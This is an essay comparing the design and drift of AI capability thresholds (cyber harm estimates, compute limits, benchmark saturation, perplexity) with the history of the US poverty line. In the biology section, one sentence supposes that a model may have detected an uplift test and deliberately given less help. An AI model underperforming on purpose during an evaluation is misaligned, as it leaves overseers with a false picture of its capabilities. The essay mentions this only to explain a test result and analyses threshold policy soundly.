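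1. They start with the harm that cybercrime would do each year without AI, about $500 billion. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound.
2. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, and choose figures for attempts, success rates and damage that add up to the total.
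3. They estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. The answer is $67.9 billion a year. About $49.7 billion of that comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and the rest from more skilled attackers.
4. They multiply the result by an exposure factor. Public access counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open release of the model's weights can count as more.
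5. They compare the result with a limit of $1 billion, a figure they take from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9).

The estimate is less precise than it looks, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the exposure factors without a source and assumed the division among types of attack. They also leave out what AI does for defenders. They rely only on the conclusion that public access to such a model exceeds the limit. This holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, since the added harm would still be about $13.6 billion.

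That conclusion holds up partly because the limit is so low. The California figure applies to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year of mostly small frauds worldwide. The limit of one billion dollars is 0.2 percent of their estimate for all cybercrime. Any popular tool that made criminals slightly more productive could exceed it, so a regulator can learn rather little from the result about which AI models are unusually dangerous.

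The researchers use the dollar estimates of harm to explain why cyber ability matters, but they base their proposed cut-off on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model completed the attack before 2026. Two models released in April 2026 have since done so, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. The researchers propose that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, and they say this rule would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Orshansky's poverty line, by contrast, would have changed with a different food plan.

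As a specification, though, it is far more exact than anything in the companies' frameworks. The developer must fix in advance the number of attempts, the testing software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). The budget matters because models do better when they can work for longer, and one that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

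The weak part of the rule is its margin for error. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the standard method the researchers name, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25 percent, so one success still satisfies the rule. That may be acceptable, since a model that has completed the attack once can evidently do it. If the researchers want protection against a lucky attempt, they will have to pick a number above zero and defend it, which they had hoped to avoid.

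The proposed shared cut-off would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act on their April models. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards for its release. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy required no response, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic was free to take precautions outside the policy, so the difference is only in what each company had committed to do.

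### Why biology has no figure yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but do not arrive at a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a model raised the chance of getting the planning right from 50 to 100 percent, the attack would become twice as likely to succeed, but it would still be very unlikely to succeed if a later stage almost always failed.

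Current tests mostly measure the planning and knowledge stages, where models are already strong. On one test of practical virology, leading models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. Physical work and skills learned by practice are probably the most important obstacles, but few tests cover them. It is unclear how much protection those obstacles give. An attacker with two independent routes through a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 19 percent chance of getting through. Laboratory automation may also make the practical work easier.

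Researchers can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime using incident records, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to learn from. Estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm therefore all depend on expert judgement. Trials with people have not resolved this uncertainty. A 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without the AI models of the time. In Anthropic's more recent results, the improvement from using AI approached a factor of 2, but Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The decline could be chance, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately given less help.

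The researchers therefore describe only what a future rule should look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a computer would run many simulations across the range of their answers. The rule would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set level, for example 2, and if the uplift came from the practical stages. A developer would thus have to act even if only about one simulation in ten came out above 2, which is a cautious margin for error. But the estimates the rule needs do not exist, and a better formula would not make up for their absence.

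### Precise tests or broad wording

A precise test lets an outsider repeat the measurement and get the same answer. It also holds competitors to the same standard, as the example of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview shows, and leaves a company less room to decide what a result means after seeing it. Limits on training compute, or on how well a model predicts text, are even more precise but less closely tied to any particular harm.

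The main objection to naming a test in advance is that it covers only what its designers thought of and becomes outdated as models improve. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It instead required an argument, based on all the available evidence, that a model was far enough from the threshold.

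Broad wording keeps attention on the harm and lets a developer use evidence that no one had planned for. But two careful people can read the same evidence and disagree, and they cannot settle the disagreement by consulting the wording. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ widely over what makes a good risk assessment. In February 2026 it reported that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Putting a number in the wording does not solve this by itself. The policy does not specify which index to use for "double the rate of progress", which models to include or how to treat error, and experts looking at much the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

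Neither approach has to cover all eight elements. A description in words of the harm, actor, capability and baseline can stand for years, and Anthropic wrote a clear one in its threshold for novel weapons. Tests go out of date within months, so the indicator, cut-off and margin for error fit better in a dated annex that the developer publishes before it tests a model. If a result then fell inside the margin, or the test had become too easy to be informative, the model would count as having crossed the threshold unless the developer publicly showed why it should not.

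## How the poverty line became difficult to change

A threshold becomes harder to change as more people use it, a process called entrenchment. This happened to the poverty line in about three years. The Office of Economic Opportunity adopted it as a working definition in May 1965, and in July 1968 the Bureau of the Budget stopped the Social Security Administration from raising it by 8 percent. Fisher reconstructed this case from the agencies' own memos and minutes, which record who objected, when, and on what grounds.

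### From a working definition to a programme rule

Advance copies of Orshansky's 1965 article reached officials late in 1964, while Sargent Shriver was setting up the Office of Economic Opportunity. Shriver sent his copy to a member of his research staff, with notes recommending that the office seriously consider adopting her measure. In March 1965 the staff briefed a council that included several Cabinet members. One of the staff's five charts on poverty compared Orshansky's two sets of thresholds, and the other four used only the lower set.

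Shriver announced the adoption of the lower set on May 2. Eight days later Leon Gilgoff, one of his research officials, wrote that the higher set "cannot be characterized as excessive". He explained that the office had chosen the lower one because its first task was "to get at the hard-core poor". That is a sensible way to decide whom to help first with limited money, but it doesn't show that a family just above the line has enough. This distinction soon faded, and by April 1966 Orshansky was reporting that most people called her lower measure the poverty level and that the higher one had become the "near poor" level.

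The new agency used the line for planning and budgeting and as an administrative guideline for running programmes, according to the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *The Measure of Poverty* (1976). The Council of Economic Advisers wanted to show a trend in its 1966 report, so the Social Security Administration calculated poverty counts going back to 1959. Within a year of the line's adoption, changing it would therefore have been inconvenient for officials whose programme rules depended on it and for economists who used it to track progress.

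The people who produced the line did not expect it to last. Robert Ball, the head of the Social Security Administration, wrote in November 1965 that one of the hardest questions of the next few years would be when and how to adjust the definition. Orshansky wrote the following spring that an unchanging standard was better for statistics but could not be kept in everyday life, "at least not for very long". In January 1967 Ida Merriam, who ran the agency's research office, thought the measure might become unacceptable in as little as five years, even with yearly adjustments for prices.

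The thresholds were also falling behind prices. In April 1965 an advisory group had decided to adjust them for changes in the cost of the economy food plan, a method it considered technically better than using consumer prices in general. But the plan cost no more in 1967 than in 1966, while other prices rose, so the line for a non-farm family of four stayed at $3,335 even though that amount bought less than it had the year before. Orshansky later told Fisher that this was one of the reasons for the attempted revision of 1968.

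### The failed revision of 1968

The Social Security Administration proposed a modest change to Orshansky's formula. It wanted to use the cost of a revised economy food plan and keep her multiplier of three. The Department of Agriculture had updated the plan to reflect what families ate in 1965 instead of 1955, and the new version cost 8 percent more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was already using the revised food plans in its own family budgets.

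On April 26, 1968, technical staff from the agencies concerned with poverty met and agreed to the proposal. They also discussed a higher multiplier based on the 1965 survey, but decided it would be "unwise to change this factor at this time". The table compares poverty lines for a non-farm family of four. The third figure is the existing line plus 8 percent, and the fourth comes from a February 1969 letter by Raymond Bowman, the Budget Bureau's head of statistical standards.

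| Method | Line for 1967 |
|---|---|
| Existing method, updated by the cost of the old food plan | $3,335 |
| 1963 line, updated by consumer prices | $3,410 |
| Revised food plan, multiplier of three | About $3,600 |
| Revised food plan, multiplier from the 1965 survey | Nearly $4,200 |

By about mid-June, the Social Security Administration had poverty counts for 1966 and 1967 under both the old and new thresholds. The new thresholds added about 2.8 million people to the 1967 count. A White House report on the condition of Black Americans was to be the first publication to use them, and the Census Bureau proposed issuing a press release with both the old and new figures a day or two before the report.

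The agreement broke down while officials were reviewing that press release. Several agencies, notably the Office of Economic Opportunity and the Council of Economic Advisers, rejected the position their own representatives had taken in April and argued against publishing the new figures. The dispute became mixed up with two others, over how the Census Bureau filled in missing incomes for 1967 and over which price index to use. But the timing suggests that the size of the increase mattered. The technical staff had been discussing a method in April, and by June their superiors could see that the press release would report 2.8 million more poor people.

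On July 16 Bowman ordered the Census Bureau to make "no change in the criteria" for 1967. He gave technical reasons: some conceptual questions were still open, the survey's food data did not yet cover a full year, and new nutritional standards were probably on the way. He also promised a task force that would start work immediately.

These reasons could justify a delay, but they do not fully explain why the committee Bowman chaired kept the old food plan in March 1969. In his letter of February 1969, Bowman wrote that the data from the 1965 food survey were available, and he used them to calculate the figure of nearly $4,200. He added that he was simply stating a fact and not implying that anyone should use the figure.

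### The reasons officials gave in private

Officials were more candid in internal papers. A Social Security Administration paper from February 1969 said that the Office of Economic Opportunity had been using the line to run several programmes, so changing it would have seriously affected their budgets or rules. The paper added that any government using such a line to run programmes would face the same difficulty, and that there was "no easy resolution".

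The promised committee first met on October 2, 1968. Merriam told it that the choice of price index was a very minor question and that the real issue was how often to adjust the line for rising living standards. A representative of the Council of Economic Advisers replied, in effect, that such an adjustment would raise the line, which was politically impossible while employment was good.

Members also stressed the need for "score-keeping" without sudden shifts in the line. They wanted a consistent measure, adjusted mainly for prices, that would show how government policy and the economy affected the number of poor families.

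The committee then asked its technical staff to recommend a price index and to study whether the line should vary by place, including between farms and elsewhere. It did not ask them to study how often to raise the line, which Merriam had called the real issue.

### What the 1969 decision fixed

In March 1969 the committee agreed to keep the 1963 thresholds for non-farm families and update them by the Consumer Price Index. *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher 1992) compares the old and new series. For a non-farm family of four, the switch raised the 1967 line from $3,335 to $3,410, about 2 percent, instead of the 8 percent the Social Security Administration had wanted. It also lowered the 1959 line from $3,059 to $2,973, because the committee applied the new index backwards from 1963 as well as forwards.

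The correction lowered the line at the start of the period and raised it at the end, so it could only shrink the recorded fall in poverty among non-farm families. The committee accepted it even though it made the government's record look slightly worse, which is some evidence that the committee was not just looking for flattering numbers. However, the correction was much smaller than the revision the committee had refused to consider.

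The committee also raised the line for farm families from 70 to 85 percent of the non-farm line, an increase of more than a fifth. The Department of Agriculture's representative had missed the March meeting and asked for this change afterwards. Some studies supported him, but he did not dispute his colleague's statement that no one could determine the right figure precisely. When the committee's secretary polled the members, some supported the change and the rest did not object. The committee thus accepted a large increase for a small group on weak evidence, although a survey-based increase of 8 percent for everyone else had failed.

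The revised thresholds became official on August 29, 1969, when the Budget Bureau directed all executive agencies to use them for statistical purposes. The directive gave the Census Bureau the job of publishing the figures, but no agency became responsible for updating the definition. From then on, the line would rise only with prices unless someone won a decision to change it. Orshansky told a newspaper in 1970 that this tended to freeze the line while buying habits and acceptable living standards kept changing.

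In 1967, three sociologists and a political scientist (S. M. Miller, Martin Rein, Pamela Roby and Bertram Gross) correctly predicted that no one would raise a budget-based poverty line until doing so became politically feasible. Before the 1960s, analysts had regularly drawn up new minimum budgets as living standards rose, which was easy because no official series or programme depended on the old ones.

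### More uses for the line

The largest new use of the poverty line in the early 1970s was in education. Title I of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act distributed federal money to school districts partly according to how many poor children lived in them. Until 1974 the formula counted children in families with incomes below $2,000, regardless of family size. Congress then replaced that cutoff with the official poverty line. By 1976 the programme was distributing $1.6 billion a year.

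Under a formula like this, a higher line can reduce some states' funding even if it costs the federal government nothing. Suppose two states share $100 million in proportion to their numbers of poor children. One has 60,000 and the other 40,000, so they get $60 million and $40 million. If a higher line adds 10,000 children to the first state's count and 20,000 to the second's, the first state's share falls to about $54 million, even though its count has risen. Its senators would then have a reason to prefer the old line.

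The real formula softened such effects because it also considered each state's spending per pupil and the number of families receiving welfare, and included a guarantee against losses. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare calculated that distributing the money only by the number of poor children would shift much more of it between states than any reasonable change in the poverty line would.

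Congress knew it was relying on an old measure, and in the same 1974 law it ordered a study of how to make the measure more accurate and current. The resulting 1976 task force report recommended no change. The report noted that any recommendation about the line would affect every other programme that used it. By then these included job training, child nutrition and the antipoverty programmes run by the Office of Economic Opportunity's successor. The Institute for Research on Poverty at the University of Wisconsin called the discussion then under way in Congress and the executive branch "potentially explosive".

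In May 1978 the 1969 order became the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 14*, with no significant changes. The directive allows agencies to publish other measures of poverty for research if they keep these clearly distinct from the standard series. But by then its warning against administrative use could have little effect, because Congress had written the poverty line into a funding formula in 1974.

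The 1981 law on annual updates to the poverty guidelines went further by tying them to the Consumer Price Index. This protects families from an administration that might let inflation erode them. But while the guidelines adjust automatically for prices, someone still has to decide to adjust them for living standards and defend that decision.

### The changes that passed in 1981

The government did revise the thresholds in 1981. The process began in November 1979, when an interagency committee heard that a Justice Department task force had found the official measure discriminatory because its thresholds were higher for families headed by men than for families of the same size headed by women. The committee had to find a remedy within the existing measure. It could also suggest other changes, provided they "would not be perceived as having a significant impact" on the number of people counted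 as poor.

It recommended using a single set of thresholds for families headed by men and by women, ending the separate farm thresholds, and adding separate figures for larger families. The Carter administration approved these changes in June 1980, and the Reagan administration reviewed and approved them again in November 1981. The Census Bureau reports, in a note to the Office of Management and Budget's directive, that the changes affected the number of poor people "only slightly".

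All three ideas came from Fendler and Orshansky's 1979 paper, which also contained their recalculated line, 20 percent higher. The committee members had the whole paper, but under their terms they could use only the parts that would hardly change the count.

A smaller change did not go through a committee. When the government began publishing a second version of the Consumer Price Index, someone at the Census Bureau decided, probably between November 1979 and October 1980, to use the new version to update the thresholds. Fisher found no record of any discussion. The two versions differed by only a tenth of a point in the year of the switch (195.3 and 195.4), so there was little to object to at the time.

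### Four causes of entrenchment

The poverty line was hard to change for at least four reasons: it affected budgets, people used it to measure progress against poverty, laws referred to it, and there was no agreed replacement. These reasons did not all apply at the same time, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The best evidence for budget effects is the Social Security Administration's statement that a change in 1968 would have disrupted programmes. That could explain why the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran those programmes, went back on its agreement. It does not explain why the Council of Economic Advisers did the same, since the Council was an advisory body and ran no such programmes.

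The budget argument is also easy to overstate. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare concluded that raising the line need not increase federal spending in most programmes, because they divided a fixed sum. In these programmes, a higher line could change which people or places got the money. The main exceptions were food stamps and child nutrition. Such exceptions matter more today, because Medicaid and food assistance both use the poverty guidelines and generally pay for everyone who qualifies.

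Score-keeping explains the Council's position better, and the minutes of October 1968 record it directly. They show that the Council wanted a consistent series, which is a sound statistical aim, and that it refused to raise the line because employment was good, which is a concern about appearances. Consistency alone cannot explain the refusal, because any one of three steps would have kept the trend readable after a revision. The Social Security Administration had already calculated two years of figures on both bases, the Census Bureau was ready to publish the old and new figures together, and the committee itself later recalculated the whole series back to 1959.

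References to the poverty line in law cannot explain the failure to revise it in 1968, because Congress did not put the line into the education formula until 1974. They later gave more people a stake in the line, but they did not fix the thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Poverty Measurement*, neither the official measure nor the SPM has a basis in statute, so the executive branch could change the official thresholds without new legislation. Congress could also choose a different measure for a particular programme, as it did in 1974 when it based eligibility for some housing aid on local median incomes. California's AI law similarly requires developers to comply with thresholds that they write themselves, which gives more people a reason to care about a revision but does not prevent one.

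The lack of an agreed replacement is the best explanation for the outcome in 1976. The task force described some changes that would raise the count and others, equally valid, that would lower it, and found that the conceptually better ones were often among the hardest to carry out. Merriam had admitted in 1968 that there was no scientific basis for setting a poverty line or deciding how to change it. Without one, anybody who disliked a proposal could point to a respectable alternative. Agreement among experts may have been necessary to change the line, but it was not enough. Technical staff agreed on a specific revision in April 1968, and in 1973 another group of them agreed that the government should revise the line every ten years, but the people who would have had to act on these agreements did not do so.

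Comparing the 1968 and 1981 revisions suggests that the size of the visible effect on the poverty count mattered more than the number of rules attached to the line. Both revisions had the support of an interagency technical group. More laws and programmes depended on the line in 1981, so the later revision should have been harder if legal references were the main obstacle. But it passed, and the most obvious difference is that it barely changed the count. Two cases cannot settle the matter, especially as the finding of discrimination gave officials a reason to act in 1981 that they had lacked in 1968.

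Revising a threshold is most useful when the old one is badly wrong, but that is also when the revision will reclassify the most cases and attract the most opposition.

### The case for stability

The case for leaving the line alone is strong, and Orshansky accepted part of it. The thresholds exist partly to show whether poverty is rising or falling. If the line rises with general living standards, poor families can become much better off while the poverty rate stays the same. If the line follows only prices, a falling rate means that a smaller share of families is below a fixed level of purchasing power. That level may be too low, but it allows consistent comparisons back to 1959.

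A measure with a known and constant fault is often more useful for tracking change over time than a series of better measures that can't be compared. Likewise, if an AI company rewrites its capability threshold with every new model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the latest model stayed below it because the model was safer or because the threshold had changed.

Stability also makes the line harder to lower. In 1971, after a report that poverty had increased, officials tried to replace the word "poverty" with "low income" in government publications. An administration willing to do that might also have found a technical argument for a lower line, and the 1976 task force confirmed that respectable ones existed. If the Social Security Administration had been able to raise the line by 8 percent in 1968 with one interagency meeting, a later government could have lowered it just as easily.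 Many people who thought the line was too low could reasonably have preferred a frozen line to one that each administration could reset.

Finally, people plan around a threshold. School districts hire teachers expecting a certain grant, and families take jobs or turn down overtime with an income limit in mind. Each revision disrupts these plans, even when it is correct, and because Orshansky's reasoning supported only a range, a small change within that range would have improved the poverty line's accuracy very little.

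These arguments are good reasons to continue an old series and to make revisions rare and hard to abuse, but weaker reasons to have only one series. In December 1967, Merriam suggested that the government run two indexes at once, one adjusted only for prices and the other also for rising productivity. The fixed index would have measured progress against a constant standard, and the moving one would have shown how many people were falling behind the rest of the country. Her colleague Lenore Epstein had made a similar suggestion that March, adding that even the fixed index should be reset after no more than ten years.

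Statisticians can publish two indexes and explain the difference, but this would not have solved the problem for programmes. An official deciding whether to admit a family whose income falls between the two lines has to use one of them.

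## How a fixed number stops tracking what it stands for

A threshold drifts when its meaning in practice changes while its text or number stays the same. This happens because the number depends on a proxy, such as a food budget or an amount of computation, whose relationship to what people care about changes. The poverty line has drifted since 1963, although people who accept the same figures disagree about whether it is now too low or too high.

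### Prices and living standards

Until 1969, officials updated the poverty line using the cost of the economy food plan. Between 1963 and 1967, that cost rose by about 6.5 percent while overall consumer prices rose by about 9 percent. As a result, the 1967 line for a non-farm family of four was $3,335, when updating it by consumer prices would have made it $3,410. The cost of food was a reasonable basis for estimating a family's other needs in 1963, but it works as a price index only if the prices of other things, such as rent, shoes and bus fares, rise at the same rate.

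The switch to the Consumer Price Index in 1969 solved this problem but kept Orshansky's multiplier of three, which assumes that food takes a third of a family's budget. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' recent surveys, food, including restaurant meals, takes up about 13 percent of household spending. As Americans have gradually become richer, they have spent most of the increase on other things, while the line has risen only with prices. It fell from about half the median family income in 1963, when the median was a little over $6,200, to about 30 percent in 2023, when the median was slightly above $100,000.

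A family at the line can therefore buy roughly what such a family could in 1963, but it is much further behind other families. The line has barely drifted if poverty means lacking a fixed set of necessities, but it has lost about two-fifths of its value if poverty means being unable to live as most people do.

Some economists argue that the line has drifted upwards instead. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the Consumer Price Index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, partly because it was slow to account for better products and for shoppers switching to cheaper ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since improved its methods, but even a small error compounds. If the index had overstated inflation by half a point a year since 1963, the 2025 line for a family of four would be about 36 percent too high (1.005^62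 ≈ 1.36), at $32,970 instead of about $24,200.

Burkhauser, Corinth, Elwell and Larrimore (2024) used a slower-rising price index and a much fuller count of income, including health insurance. By their measure, poverty fell from 19.5 percent in 1963 to 1.6 percent in 2019, while the official rate fell only to 10.5 percent. Much of that difference comes from the fuller count of income, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the price index. Prices may also have risen faster for poor families than for others, in which case a correction based on average shoppers would be too large. Officials considered a slower-rising index in 2019 but did not adopt it.

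Both complaints could be correct. An income at the poverty line may buy more than it did in 1963 and still be much lower relative to what most families have. Better price data can settle only the first complaint, because the second depends on what the line is for.

### A poverty line of $140,000

In November 2025 the investment strategist Michael Green argued in his essay *My Life Is a Lie* that the poverty line for a family of four should be around $140,000. As part of his case, he updated Orshansky's formula directly. He wrote that families now spend only 5 to 7 percent of their budgets on food at home, and that the multiplier should therefore be about 16 instead of 3.

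The answer depends heavily on that percentage. Green took $31,200 as the official line, and a third of that is $10,400:

$10,400 × 16 = $166,400

But Orshansky's third included food eaten away from home. With all food at 13 percent of spending, the multiplier is about 7.7:

$10,400 × 7.7 = about $80,000

Counting restaurant meals as food, as Orshansky did, cuts the line by more than half.

Even with the right percentage, updating the multiplier changes what the line measures. The invented family from earlier spends $2,000 of its $6,000 on food, with a food plan of $1,040 and a poverty line of $3,120. If everyone's income doubles, prices stay the same, and families spend the whole increase on things other than food, food falls to a sixth of spending. The multiplier then rises to six and the line rises to $6,240. An income of $4,000 was above the old line and is far below the new one, although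 it buys exactly what it did before.

A little algebra explains why. If F is the cost of the food plan, A is what an average family spends on food and T is its total spending, then the multiplier is T ÷ A and:

poverty line = F × (T ÷ A) = T × (F ÷ A)

In the example, F ÷ A is 52 percent, so the line is always 52 percent of what an average family spends. Regularly updating the multiplier turns Orshansky's formula into a relative poverty line. There are good arguments for a relative line, but anyone who wants one should argue for it openly rather than present it as a routine correction.

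Green also added up a budget for housing, childcare, health care and other costs, which came to about $136,500 before tax. Economists including Jeremy Horpedahl and Tyler Cowen rejected his conclusion. A common objection was that he had treated what typical families spend as the minimum a family needs. His line was also far above the median household income, which was about $84,000 in 2024 for households of all sizes. Most of the country would fall below it, so it would not be much use for finding the people in hardship.

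Green had a point about childcare, the largest item in his budget. Families with two working parents and small children have to cover childcare, which few families did in 1963, and adjusting the poverty line for prices doesn't add that cost. The Supplemental Poverty Measure handles this better because it bases its thresholds on recent spending on basic goods and subtracts childcare and medical costs from a family's resources. Its line for a family of four that rents is about $41,700, far below Green's $140,000.

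### Limits on training compute

Some AI laws use a fixed threshold that does not adjust automatically. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Computation, or "compute", is a proxy for ability, with the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins.

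The proxy weakens as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today, just enough for California's law to cover it. At that rate:

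- After 24 months, three halvings have reduced the requirement to 1.5 × 10^25. California's law no longer covers a new model with the same ability, but the European presumption still does.
- After 32 months, a fourth halving has reduced it to 7.5 × 10^24, which is below both cut-offs.

Better training after the first stage can speed this up. Suppose that at 24 months a developer finds a reinforcement learning method that improves a model as much as tripling its first-stage compute would. The first stage then needs only 5 × 10^24 operations. If reinforcement learning takes another 1 × 10^24, the total is 6 × 10^24 and the model falls below both cut-offs eight months earlier. The developer can also let the finished model work longer on each problem, which improves its answers without adding to training compute.

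The halving time is uncertain. The published version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. The table shows how long it would take for an ability that now requires 10^26 operations to require only 10^25.

| Compute needed halves every | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 27 months |
| 22 months | 73 months |

The estimate is also based on how well models predicted text from two standard collections, not on how well they could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It is an average over eleven years, and today's rate may be different. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a compute cut-off would let a tenfold improvement through in about six years. The poverty line has kept the same multiplier for about ten times as long.

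Meanwhile, compute gets cheaper and developers use more of it, so more models exceed 10^25 operations. A cut-off that once covered only the few most advanced models eventually covers many ordinary ones. Lawmakers should raise the cut-off if they want to regulate only the most advanced developers, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. The European Commission can amend the cut-off and designate models below it, but these powers don't determine which aim it should pursue.

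Anthropic once used something like a price index for compute. Its October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts gains in efficiency as if they were extra computation. A model trained with twice the compute by a method twice as efficient would meet that threshold. Because the measure could miss improvements made after the first stage of training, the policy also required an assessment after six months of such improvements. Time is a crude indicator, but using it doesn't require agreement on how to measure a training method's efficiency.

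### When every model passes the test

A test seems closer to the real concern than compute does, because it measures something a model can do. But a test can saturate, which means that most models score near the maximum and its scores no longer distinguish them.

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is a well-documented example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Scores rose by 42.5 points in the first three years and by 3.8 points in the next two. Models kept improving after 2023, but the exam had few questions left on which they could gain points. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can hardly score above 93 percent.

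Saturation affects a cut-off differently depending on where it is set. If a developer requires safeguards at 80 percent, every new model crosses the cut-off, so the result is clear but may no longer mean much. If the cut-off is 95 percent, even a dangerous model may never reach it because some of the questions are faulty. At a cut-off in between, such as 91 percent, a couple of ambiguous questions could decide whether the developer has to apply safeguards.

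The more serious problem is that the test may have covered only the easy part of causing harm. A low score on a biology exam is decent evidence that a model cannot guide someone through making a weapon, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because the exam leaves out the laboratory work. The same test could therefore reassure people about the weak models of 2022 and be nearly useless for a strong one in 2026, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests.

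Replacing a saturated test with a harder one makes the differences between models measurable again, but nobody can compare a score of 40 percent on the new test with 90 percent on the old one unless some models have taken both. An index of many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the models they share to connect old and new tests. But the index depends on a statistical model and on the choice of tests, and few of those tests directly measure dangerous capabilities.

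### A baseline frozen in 2023

Developers can also compare a model with a baseline that stays fixed over time. A note in Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of the baseline.

A frozen baseline lets a developer detect small increases that add up. Suppose that each year's model makes attackers 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous year's model did, and that a developer must act at 1.5 times. If the developer always compares a model with its predecessor, it measures 1.2 every year and never has to act, even though attackers are about 2.5 times as likely to succeed after five years (1.2⁵). If it uses a frozen baseline, the third model reaches about 1.7 and crosses the cut-off.

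However, a comparison with 2023 gradually stops describing any choice the developer has. If anyone can already download a model that makes attackers 2.4 times as likely to succeed as they were in 2023, withholding a new model that would make them 2.5 times as likely does little good. Both models look alarming when measured against 2023, and the comparison doesn't show that the second adds almost nothing. A developer deciding on a release would want to know both how much attackers' chances have risen since 2023 and how much more the new model would raise them.

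The second question is also convenient for a company, since every developer can point to the others. Anthropic allows this kind of argument, which it calls "marginal risk analysis", but requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. This is a reasonable way to use both comparisons without letting the relative one replace the absolute one.

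A frozen baseline also becomes harder to measure. In 2024 researchers could still give a control group a search engine and an AI model from the previous year. By 2030 they may struggle to find volunteers who haven't learned from later models, or a search engine without a later model built in. The control group would then do better than people did in 2023, so the new model would appear to add less to the 2023 baseline than it does. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the old models running and storing the results of early trials, to at least check how much control groups have changed.

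Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two baselines. One is the fastest progress the company saw before AI contributed much to research, which is a historical fact. The other is the progress it would expect today without AI's help. The company has to guess this, and guessing gets harder each year because less of the research is done without AI. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

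### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed an indicator that avoids some of these problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

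A model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next one. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8:

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 = 4

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the same three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its loss would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit on perplexity is a floor that developers promise not to go below.

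OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. It calls these figures perplexity, but they must be losses, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 and that the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. These are small changes for such a large difference in what the models can do.

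*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If developers had agreed on a limit 0.08 below the current loss, they would have had more than three and a half years to prepare at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

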